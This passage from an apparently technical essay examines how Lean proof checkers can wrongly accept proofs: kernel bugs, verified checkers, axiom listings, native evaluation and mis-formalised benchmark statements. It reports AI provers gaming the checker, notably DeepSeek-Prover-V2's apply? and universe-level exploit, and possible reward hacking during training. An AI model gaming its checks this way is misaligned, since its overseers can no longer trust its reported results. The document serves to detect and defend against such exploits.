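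Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, is betting against this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he is confident in his bet because there are many ways to inspect a Lean proof, and a trick that passes the kernel tends to look odd when the proof is inspected another way. For example, if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source code, the frontend rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A script could run this test on every definition in a proof.

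Anyone producing trusted labels could easily add such a script, although it can catch only bugs where the frontend is stricter than the kernel. The rest of Thomas's argument applies less well to labeling, because it relies on skilled people studying a suspicious proof, and a batch of several thousand labels on obscure statements would not get that attention.

There is still little sign that provers cheat in this way without being asked. In December, Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. Max is less sure. He thinks some of the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to the Lean developers may have turned up because a model in training was cheating for reward, not because OpenAI was looking for them. Breitner knows only about cases that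 have reached him, and a company might not publish what happens in its training runs. His observation is still the best available evidence that the July proof was a demonstration and not a typical product of an AI prover.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Paulson drew a different lesson from the events of July. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, he objects to how much Lean and similar systems put in their kernels. Lean and Rocq are based on dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, as in "lists of length n". Their kernels contain rules for inductive types and recursive functions, and code for running computations. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, and several of the Rocq bugs were in the check on recursive functions.

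Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light use a simpler logic than Lean's, and their kernels have no built-in rules for trees or recursion. When a user defines a type of trees, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler existing objects and must prove, through the kernel, that the construction behaves as trees should. A mistake in this code normally leads to a failed proof and an error message, whereas a mistake in Lean's kernel can lead to a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long, so one person can read all of it.

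Paulson points to Candle as an alternative, a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only theorems that follow from its logic. Kumar is one of Candle's authors. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the Lean bug "cheekily" in the launch of his company, which uses Candle. He therefore had a commercial reason to embarrass Lean, but the bug was real.

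Paulson acknowledges Isabelle's past soundness bugs and writes that, for all he knows, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". Isabelle accepted the circular definitions of 2015 although its kernel was already simple, because even a small trusted base has to include the rules for accepting definitions.

A small kernel also has disadvantages. It has to carry out every calculation as a series of elementary steps, whereas Lean's kernel can evaluate a function directly. HOL Light normally keeps the theorem and discards the proof steps, but Lean stores the complete proof, so nanoda can recheck it without running the author's code. Candle cannot read Lean proofs, so it does not immediately help anyone whose prover writes in Lean and uses Mathlib.

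Paulson's diagnosis fits the Collatz bug well, since the fault was in the sort of code he would move out of the kernel. But his remedy combines two separate ideas, a simpler kernel and a proof that the kernel is correct. Lean's developers could adopt the second without giving up their logic, and they had done so by the end of the year.

### A verified checker and the Riemann Hypothesis

After July, the Lean developers encouraged people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a checker, had 36 by December. The developers also began to simplify Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. But Breitner thought the real fix was a checker proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but the theory behind it was unfinished.

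On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner began an experiment with Claude's help. He modified nanoda so that it would use set theory, a simpler and better understood system, to justify each of its steps. For example, if the checker replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

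One surviving by-product is a tool that rebuilds any inductive type, including nested ones, from a few basic types such as pairs and natural numbers, and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. Isabelle does something similar. The tool deals with the part of Lean that contained the Collatz bug. Breitner later produced con-leche, a formally verified checker.

Its first major test came within months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it.

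A successful build would not have justified that confidence. Alpöge's library was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September that this version could display check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, and Trail of Bits stress that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel. The exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, was what mattered.

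*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's results. Nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 compiled files. Con-leche also confirmed that the theorem matched the trusted statement, a check that had until then depended on comparator.

Con-leche's verdict addresses the problem raised by the false Collatz disproof more directly than another unverified kernel's could. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the full joint statement, which describes a formal proof that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee holds if set theory is sound. It also covers flaws in Lean's logic, which no number of ordinary kernels would detect, because they all implement the same rules. It still requires trust in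 the compiler and computer used to run con-leche.

Sutherland's results also include several outcomes that a careless script could have turned into wrong labels. Lean4lean hit its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of the types in the proof. Sutherland marks this as "declined" and notes that it is not a rejection. A pipeline that required every checker to accept the proof, and recorded anything else as a failure, would have rejected it. Requiring more checkers will make this happen more often, so extra protection against false accepts can raise the false reject rate.

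None of these checkers can verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib. The match was less certain for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which OpenAI announced a solution in September. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that community members had built their own checkers and run them on the Lean proof, which passed. The magazine reports that mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

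## Proofs accepted with gaps, added axioms or trusted compiled code

An invalid proof can also be labeled valid when the kernel has no bug. The software around the kernel may report success for a theorem that the kernel never checked, or the kernel may accept a theorem because of an extra assumption.

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models that write Lean proofs, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when the checker accepts its proof. Andy Jiang's forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) began by reporting a record 49 problems solved on PutnamBench, a set of about 650 formalised problems from an American university competition. The next day Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's technical report used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed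 to prove nothing else of substance.

People use the `apply?` tactic while writing a proof. It searches Lean's library for theorems that might help with the current step and prints suggestions. If no suggestion completes the step, it fills the gap with `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any step without a proof. Mathematicians also type `sorry` to leave a step for later. Lean normally warns when a theorem contains `sorry`, but it gave no such warning for DeepSeek's proofs.

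In one of the two sample proofs, the placeholder covered the entire problem. The problem concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives zero). The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof converts ab into a cardinal number, Lean's general notion of the size of a set, and back, then does the same to n. These conversions are trivial. The proof leaves the inequality between the converted values to `apply?` and never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

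### A theorem that Lean never recorded

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the missing warning to two errors that hid each other. When part of a file contains an error, Lean reports it, inserts a placeholder and continues. It then suppresses later errors that involve the placeholder, to avoid a flood of follow-up messages. This is safe only if Lean has already reported the first error. In the affected versions, `apply?` inserted this kind of placeholder without reporting anything.

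The second error came from the conversion to cardinal numbers. Like Rocq, Lean assigns types to universe levels, and the conversion left one level undetermined. Lean detected this but suppressed the error message because the message involved the placeholder. It also stopped processing the theorem before the stage at which it sends a theorem to the kernel, records it and warns about any `sorry`. The user therefore saw no errors or warnings, although Lean had not recorded the theorem.

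Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classed this as a user interface bug. It was not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. A later proof that cited it would fail with an unknown-name error. But a pipeline that issues labels doesn't need to cite the theorem later, so it would not trigger that error. Huajian Xin said that the checking software for DeepSeek's previous prover relied on warning messages and that V2 should use the same method, so a proof that produced no messages counted as correct. Building the whole project also succeeded. lean4checker, which sends recorded theorems through the kernel a second time, passed too because the false theorem had not been recorded.

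DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which was nearly a year old. Version 4.13.0 had already restored the warning in cases like these. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed the underlying fault in 4.20.0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected solutions, two on PutnamBench from the 7B model and one on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on a proof search tool, also calls the two PutnamBench proofs incorrect. Forum users checked all 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published and found only one invalid. It was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the headline score of 88.9% on the test half did not change.

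Nobody outside DeepSeek could check how many of its PutnamBench proofs were valid, because it had not published them by early May, when the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked the forum for a reliable number to use in a talk. Jason Rute, who works on AI provers, expected the true count to be close to 49, because the known cases of wrongly accepted proofs came from the smaller model and the PutnamBench record came from the larger one.

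Rute was also surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` more often, since the tactic seemed able to solve everything. Zhu's explanation accounts for this, because the tactic escaped detection only when the proof also contained a universe-level error, which the 7B model had found a way to produce. DeepSeek's technical report had presented the 7B model's success with cardinal numbers as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* suggests that the skill may have been the exploit, which would explain how a small model solved problems that a model almost a hundred times larger did not.

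### How to read a list of axioms

The `sorry` placeholder uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a "proof" of any statement. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems it relies on. Lean's manual describes seven standard axioms, including `sorryAx`, but only three are part of ordinary mathematics.

The axiom `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets us build new objects by treating some old ones as the same. For example, if we represent fractions as pairs of numbers, it makes (1, 2) and (2, 4) the same fraction, one half. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one, even if there is no method for finding it.

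Suppose a theorem is called `bound`. A clean listing might be:

`'bound' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`

A listing of any subset of the three axioms is also clean, as is a message that the theorem does not depend on any axioms. A listing such as `[propext, sorryAx]` is unclean because `sorryAx` indicates a gap in the proof of `bound` or of a theorem it relies on.

| What the command prints | What it means | What label to issue |
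|---|---|---|
| Only the three mathematical axioms, some of them or none | The proof has no visible gap or added assumption | "True", for the formal statement |
| `sorryAx` | Something in the chain of proofs is missing | None |
| A name that the file's author declared | The theorem holds if that assumption does | None, unless somebody has vetted the assumption |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a name containing `native_decide` | The proof relies on a result from compiled code | Depends on whether the pipeline trusts compiled code |
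| "Unknown constant" | Lean has no theorem of that name | None |

A declared axiom can make a problem trivial, because a prover can "prove" a statement P by citing a declaration that P holds. In Jiang's thread, Rute recalled an accidental case in which his team's earlier prover, Graph2Tac, came across an axiom of False that the team had not thought to exclude. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding axioms in the files that state the problems and in any files those import.

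The same weakness affects the usual way of publishing a benchmark. Authors state each problem as a theorem and put `sorry` where the proof should go, so that Lean accepts the file. A prover working in the same environment can then cite the unproved theorem as its own solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a problem without making it available for citation. Listing the axioms behind a solution would also reveal this, because `sorryAx` carries over to every theorem that cites the unproved one. The check marks in Lean's editor would not reveal it, because, as the Lean Language Reference warns, they appear even when a theorem depends on another whose proof is incomplete.

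### Would a listing have exposed the DeepSeek proofs?

As far as Zhu knew, DeepSeek did not use the command. The command would not have printed `sorryAx` on Lean 4.9.0, because Lean had recorded no theorem to examine. When David Xu tried it on the miniF2F case, Lean returned "unknown constant". Zhu expected the command to fail on all three proofs for the same reason, although he could not reproduce the second PutnamBench proof, which DeepSeek seemed to have printed with faulty indentation.

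Checking the axiom listing would therefore have exposed these proofs only if the pipeline treated a missing listing as a failure. A script that rejected only proofs whose listing contained `sorryAx` would have accepted them. Rute proposed the stricter rule that a theorem passes only if the command prints its axioms and all of them are among the three mathematical ones.

The forum took two days to reach this answer, partly because a separate bug gave the opposite impression. Some people had tested the miniF2F proof on Lean 4.19.0, then the newest version, where the command reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. Zhu found that this version could add a faulty theorem to Lean's general records but not to the kernel's. The command skipped anything missing from the kernel's records, including the theorem being examined. But Lean 4.19.0 did report an error when it processed the file.

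| Lean version | Messages about a gap combined with a universe-level error | Axiom listing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9.0 | None | "Unknown constant" |
| 4.15.0 | A warning about `sorry` | `sorryAx` |
| 4.19.0 | An error | No axioms |

A pipeline would have failed on 4.9.0 if it checked only the messages, and on 4.19.0 if it checked only the listing. Using both checks works in all three versions. Zhu called the combination an ad hoc solution, since a future prover might find a fault that defeats both.

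A more robust approach starts from the theorem the prover was supposed to prove. SafeVerify, a tool by the forum user GasStationManager, compares a compiled submission with a compiled file that states the target theorem, and it reported that the miniF2F theorem was "not found in submission". Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention the `apply?` fault as one that comparator does not address, but comparator also looks for the target theorem in the submission, so it would probably have rejected the proof too.

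They also recommend using patched versions of Lean, which is sensible for new proofs but can cause valid old proofs to be labelled wrong. A forum user called RexWang reran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions on Lean 4.19.0, and Lean rejected 73 of them. At least 72 of these had passed on 4.9.0, and most failed only because the library had since renamed a theorem they used. If a pipeline had recorded these rejections as wrong answers, the upgrade would have removed one false accept and added more than seventy false rejects.

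### The re-audit of August 2026

The forum's check covered one benchmark and only the solutions that DeepSeek chose to publish. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the listing on every proof that compiled in their experiments. They tested three provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B) on two mathematics and two physics benchmarks. Their aim was to test a search method that breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the plans that have scored well so far. A plan scores higher when more of the proofs based on it compile.

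The DeepSeek model on PutnamBench was the only combination that produced proofs that compiled but depended on `sorryAx`. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 659, before and after the audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Wrong labels among "solved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
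| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

On miniF2F, the forum had found one invalid proof in 439. The much higher error rates on PutnamBench are partly due to difficulty, as in the invented example for Rocq, since the model found valid proofs for few problems. Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to add five solved problems, but only one remained after the audit.

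The errors also changed which model looked better, because they all favoured DeepSeek's model. With guided search and 128 attempts, it seemed to beat Goedel-Prover by 44 problems to 36. The audit reduced the count for DeepSeek's model to 25 and left Goedel-Prover's at 36.

With the larger budget of 128 attempts, guided search produced 19 invalid proofs and independent attempts produced 8. Guided search also found more valid proofs, and the share of invalid ones was nearly the same with both methods, so the figures don't show that it favours exploits over valid proofs. Its scoring does give extra attempts to a plan that leads to a successful exploit. Vamshi and Yang allow that their search could increase the number of exploits from a model that already produces them, but they do not attribute the difference to it.

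The experiments ran on Lean 4.15.0, which should have printed a warning about `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang describe the standard check as a scan of the source text for the word `sorry`. A proof that uses `apply?` need not contain that word, which probably explains how these proofs passed the check. If so, the pipeline had a separate fault that upgrading from Lean 4.9.0 to a version with a working warning did not fix.

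The exploit never succeeded on the physics benchmarks. In one of them, DeepSeek's model produced the exploit's patterns on one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model had learned too little formalised physics to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, an exploit learned in one subject does not necessarily cause wrong labels in another, at least for a small model.

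An axiom listing can't reveal kernel bugs or misformalised statements, but the audit was exhaustive for the fault it looked for. It found no cases in two of the three provers, which is good evidence that their proofs in these experiments were free of that fault.

Other provers have exploited different faults in the software around the kernel. Many search programs send Lean one tactic at a time through the REPL, a tool that passes code to Lean and returns the response. An older version did not have the kernel check what each tactic supplied. According to *NanoProof* (2026), a prover produced 12 incorrect proofs on the validation half of miniF2F that passed when checked this way. The REPL's developers have since added a check of the whole proof after every step, and *NanoProof* also runs each finished proof directly in Lean. The developers of another prover, LongCat-Flash-Prover, found nine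 patterns of invalid proofs that their checks had accepted.

### Results from compiled code

Some proofs have no gaps but still depend on an assumption. For example, a proof that a large number is prime may need a long calculation. The kernel can do the calculation by working through the definitions, but this can be very slow. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it. The tactic `native_decide` adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, so the kernel does not repeat the calculation.

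A proof that relies on compiled code depends on the compiler being correct. It also depends on any replacement code, because a library's author can attach a fast version to a function, and the compiler will use it instead of the function's logical definition, while the kernel still uses the definition. If the two ever give different answers, someone can prove one answer through the kernel and the other through compiled code, which is a contradiction.

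The text-cutting bug that the security company Trail of Bits reported in September 2026 was a disagreement of this kind. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. For a one-byte piece starting astronomically far past the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits used the text "a truly marvelous proof" as its example. Ordinary evaluation showed that the piece was empty, while native evaluation showed that it contained those words.

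An empty text therefore equalled a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had announced a complete formalisation of the theorem that took 13 million lines of Lean. Because the theorem is true, Trail of Bits' short proof would have produced a correct label, but only by accident.

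The problem was visible in the proof's axiom listing, which contained the three mathematical axioms and a fourth entry, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. This entry was an assumption about one run of compiled code, so a pipeline that accepted only the three mathematical axioms would have rejected the proof even if nobody had known about the bug. The Lean developers merged a fix for the compiled code's unsafe use of memory about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

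Up to Lean 4.28.0, listings showed all native evaluation under general names such as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29.0, `native_decide` has created a separate axiom for each calculation, such as the fourth entry. A script that looked only for the old name would have passed the Fermat proof. Checking against a list of permitted axioms avoids this problem, and also the problem of the missing listing on Lean 4.9.0.

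Native evaluation can also hide other assumptions. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, describes a feature that lets the compiler replace one function with another if somebody has proved them equal. He derived such an equality from a false axiom, then used native evaluation to prove a false result. The listing showed the axiom for native evaluation but not the false axiom. A reviewer willing to trust the compiler would have seen nothing else to object to. So when a listing contains an axiom for native evaluation, it may omit other assumptions.

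### The cost of a ban

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that pipelines disallow native evaluation or restrict it carefully. A ban is easy to enforce but rejects valid proofs. When Oleg Murk gave SafeVerify a proof by native evaluation that 2 + 2 = 4, the tool rejected it because it had no way to confirm the arithmetic. According to the Lean Language Reference, lean4checker and comparator cannot check such proofs either, because they do not have access to the compiler. Anyone who wants a second kernel to confirm a label therefore cannot use native evaluation.

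The loss is negligible for 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel can do the sum. Longer calculations are harder to replace. One miniF2F problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors, of which there are 11. DeepSeek's solution had Lean calculate this without native evaluation, which took minutes and about 17.8 gigabytes of memory. It did not finish on a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

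When Xu ran the axiom listing on all 439 miniF2F solutions, two returned the same error, "unknown constant". One was the invalid `apply?` proof. The other was apparently this valid proof, which had run out of memory before Lean could record it. SafeVerify also failed to process the valid proof at first, but accepted it on a machine with more memory. A pipeline should therefore rerun such proofs with more memory instead of recording a failure.

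A better proof can sometimes avoid the calculation. The numbers with exactly three divisors are the squares of primes, whose divisors are 1, the prime and the square itself. Since 31² is 961 and the next prime's square, 37², is 1,369, it is enough to count the 11 primes up to 31. This proof needs almost no computation. But the only known proof of some statements may be a long search through cases, and if the search is too long for the kernel, a ban leaves them without a label.

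The missing labels would mostly concern statements about large finite searches. A ban could therefore remove the questions needed to choose between two candidate truth features if they disagreed mainly on such statements. However, a missing label can be less harmful than a wrong one, because it does not count against the correct candidate. Allowing unrestricted native evaluation would put every label at risk, not only those that need long calculations, as the Fermat case shows.

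Some of the loss can be recovered. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside particular well-tested tactics, such as `bv_decide`. The compiler still has to be correct, but the proof's author can't choose an arbitrary function to run. Newer versions of Lean also give each native calculation its own axiom, so an auditor could accept a proof provisionally and have the kernel repeat only those calculations on a larger machine. If a prover is rewarded for every accepted proof, banning native evaluation during training and running a slower second check on the statements that need it would be safer than trusting the compiler throughout.

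## Wrong formal statements in five theorem-proving benchmarks

An axiom listing shows what a proof assumes, but not whether the theorem answers the original question. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five benchmarks that developers use to score AI provers in Lean. Each problem pairs a question in ordinary language with a formal statement, and the prover gets credit for proving the formal statement.

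Besides miniF2F, the collections are ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), FormalMath (5,560 problems at both levels), CombiBench (100 problems in combinatorics) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). The auditors ran automatic checks on 13 released variants of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Only 398 had a certificate, which is evidence of a fault that a machine can verify.

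### Why the counts are not error rates

Neither almost half nor 4% is a reliable estimate of the share of formal statements that are wrong. Many of the 10,318 entries repeat a problem found in another entry. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain identical statements, which their publishers split differently into validation and test sets. Counting each problem once leaves about 6,800. One statement can also trigger several checks.

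Most findings are only warnings, and a warning can concern a correct statement. One miniF2F problem gives this equation and asks for a proof that its positive solution is 13:

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0

The original formal statement included three assumptions that the denominators are not zero. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected the whole benchmark by hand in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* and removed these assumptions, because the competition did not give them to contestants. The corrected statement therefore contains three divisions without an assumption that the divisor is nonzero, which one of the automatic checks is designed to detect. The statement is still true, because Lean treats division by zero as zero and the equation then fails whenever a denominator is zero. Changes like this help explain why the hand-corrected miniF2F has more findings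 (181 or 193, depending on the version) than an early Lean 4 version of the original (79).

The 398 certificates are better evidence, but half of them, 199, are for axioms declared in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. One of the auditors' examples is the axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. Such an axiom lets the prover use a fact without proving it, but does not let it prove anything false. Another 79 certificates are counterexamples, specific values for which the formal statement fails.

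FormalMath, the largest collection, has no declared axioms and 141 certificates for 5,560 problems, or 2.5%. The certificates cover only faults that a program can prove, and people who read the statements find many more. Ospanov and colleagues found an error in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements, whereas the automatic checks certified 13 findings in the early version's 488 problems.

### Missing assumptions and missing goals

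A problem from a 1991 Asian-Pacific competition is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is marked in red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first CombiBench version omitted the requirement that the 997 points be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false. A pipeline that turns proofs of negations into labels would mark the true theorem "false".

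A theorem with fewer assumptions is stronger, so it is harder to prove or, as here, false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless class missing assumptions as specification errors, which they say typically make a problem easier. Their description does fit a missing condition on something the prover has to find. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup, a kind of subgroup defined for a prime p, for some prime p that divides 312. The formal version does not require p to be prime. Choosing p = 1 works trivially, so the checker would accept a proof that has nothing to do with the exercise.

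A missing assumption can also be harmless. The audit's first example is an exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, and its formal version omits "finite-dimensional". The result holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, although the auditors write that it needs the omitted condition. A proof of the formal version therefore also solves the exercise, and the label "true" is correct.

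Dropping part of the goal always makes a problem easier, or at least no harder. A 1983 problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad takes a triangle with sides a, b and c and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

The original problem also requires finding when the two sides are equal, but the miniF2F version includes only the inequality. If an answer proves the inequality correctly but gives the wrong condition for equality, the checker tests only the inequality and labels the answer "correct", which is a false accept.

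Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, found the same fault while comparing miniF2F with a set of olympiad problems that people had checked. They also describe a case where the formal statement differs from the question in words but is not obviously easier or harder. A 1962 olympiad problem circulates in two versions, one with an extra square root over the left side of an inequality. In miniF2F, the question in words uses one version and the formal statement uses the other. The solutions run from −1 up to about 0.65 in the version in words and about 0.30 in the formal version. Each statement is true with its own limits, so the label "true" happens to be right, but the proof behind it is about a different question.

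### Theorems whose assumptions contradict each other

A theorem is called vacuous if its assumptions can't all hold at once, because any conclusion then follows from them. An early CombiBench problem concerned an infinite word made of the letters a and b with minimal period N, meaning that N is the shortest distance after which the word repeats. The formal version had two assumptions, that N is a period and that no smaller number is. By Lean's definition, 0 is a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The smaller numbers include 0, so the two assumptions contradict each other.

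A model used this contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines, without using anything about letters or words. The kernel was right to accept the proof. Unlike the proofs of False in Rocq, this contradiction can't be used to prove other theorems, because it depends on assumptions that only this theorem makes. But the label is worthless for this question, because the same assumptions would also prove the opposite conclusion, so whichever answer somebody formalised would be labelled "true".

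One FormalMath problem describes a sequence in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to show that n divides the nth term. The formal version omits "positive", so the property must also hold for n = 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence has the property, which makes the theorem vacuous and every conclusion provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a missing condition, like the 997 points, but the wrong label there goes in the opposite direction, because omitting "distinct" made a true theorem unprovable.

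### Lean's arithmetic conventions

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs where mathematicians would call the result undefined. The natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and 9/2 is 4. These conventions are consistent and do not make the kernel unsound, but they cause errors when someone copies a formula into Lean without noticing that its meaning has changed.

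Subtraction in a formal statement can reverse the answer to a problem. In one FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and the task is to find how the sets are related.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same formula on Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

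The set M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, N is missing 1 and 2, so N is a proper subset of M. The kernel would therefore accept a proof of the wrong answer, and a prover could refute the right one.

Division by zero spoils a ProofNet exercise in a similar way. The exercise asks for a proof that

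(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²)(b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n).

The formal version numbers the terms from 0, as Lean usually does. The first term in each bracket on the right is then 0·a² and b²/0, both of which are 0 in Lean. If there is only one term and a and b are both 1, the statement becomes 1 ≤ 0. The formal version of this true inequality is therefore false, and its negation can be proved.

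The same convention can also make a false claim provable. For example, the equation 1/x = 0 has no solution, but in Lean x = 0 solves it. The direction of the error depends on the particular statement.

### How programs check a statement

The audit's automatic checks examine a formal statement without trying to prove it. Most look for a risky operation and then for a reason why it is safe. If a statement contains a/b, for instance, the check tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is not zero, and issues a warning if it can't. An assumption such as 0 < b is enough. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, these attempts succeed for about 60% of the operations that are safe, so the other 40% cause false alarms.

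Two other checks can produce a certificate. One looks for a counterexample by trying small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The other tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Success in either check proves that the statement is faulty, but both find only faults that are easy to expose. A search through small whole numbers would probably not have found the 997 coinciding points, whose coordinates are real numbers.

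A full AI prover can check statements more thoroughly. When the prover of Lin and colleagues fails to prove a statement, it tries to prove the negation. They also report that people examined a sample of the unsolved problems in an older dataset and judged more than 80% of them to be wrongly formalised. Wrong formalisations are more common among the unsolved problems than in the whole dataset, because a false statement has no proof, while provers solve many of the correctly formalised problems.

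In a collection of textbook theorems, nearly every original claim is true, so a proof of a formal statement's negation almost always means that the claim was mistranslated. A pipeline that used such proofs to assign negative labels would mostly be labeling true claims as false. The problem would be smaller for open questions, where many of the claims are false, but a prover would still find a simple translation error more easily than a difficult disproof.

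### How well language models spot a mismatch

The automatic checks don't use the natural-language question, so they can't detect a missing goal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models can. They asked each model about six kinds of error in each of 92 problems with known faults or corrections, for a total of 552 yes-or-no judgements per model.

| Model | Share of its "error" verdicts that were right | Share of real errors it found | Accuracy |
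|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 30% | 87% | 68.1% |
| Gemini Flash, with extended reasoning | 30% | 85% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 24% | 91% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.2, without it | 20% | 88% | 39.1% |

The models found most of the errors but raised two to four false alarms for each one they found. The figures imply that only about one in six of the 552 judgements should have been "error", so a program that always answered "no error" would have been more accurate than any of the models, though it would have found no errors. The auditors recommend the models only as a first screen before human review. The models were good enough for that, and cost between $0.48 and $13.71 to run on the whole set.

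The models did best on wrong definitions and on missing or extra conditions. They did worst on what the auditors call formalization errors, which include dropped goals and contradictory assumptions. The contradiction check can catch some contradictory assumptions, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but a mechanical check can't detect a dropped goal.

The auditors labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them real. When models sorted the real warnings from the false alarms, the best one matched 83.3% of the labels, which is not much better than the 76% it would have scored by calling every warning real.

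These models are all from 2025, and they only read the statements. The prompt for a newer audit, reproduced in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), suggests that the model also test definitions on special cases and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems. This change is promising because the model would test the statement instead of only giving an opinion about it. For example, trying the case where all 997 points coincide would have revealed the fault immediately.

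### The revision of miniF2F

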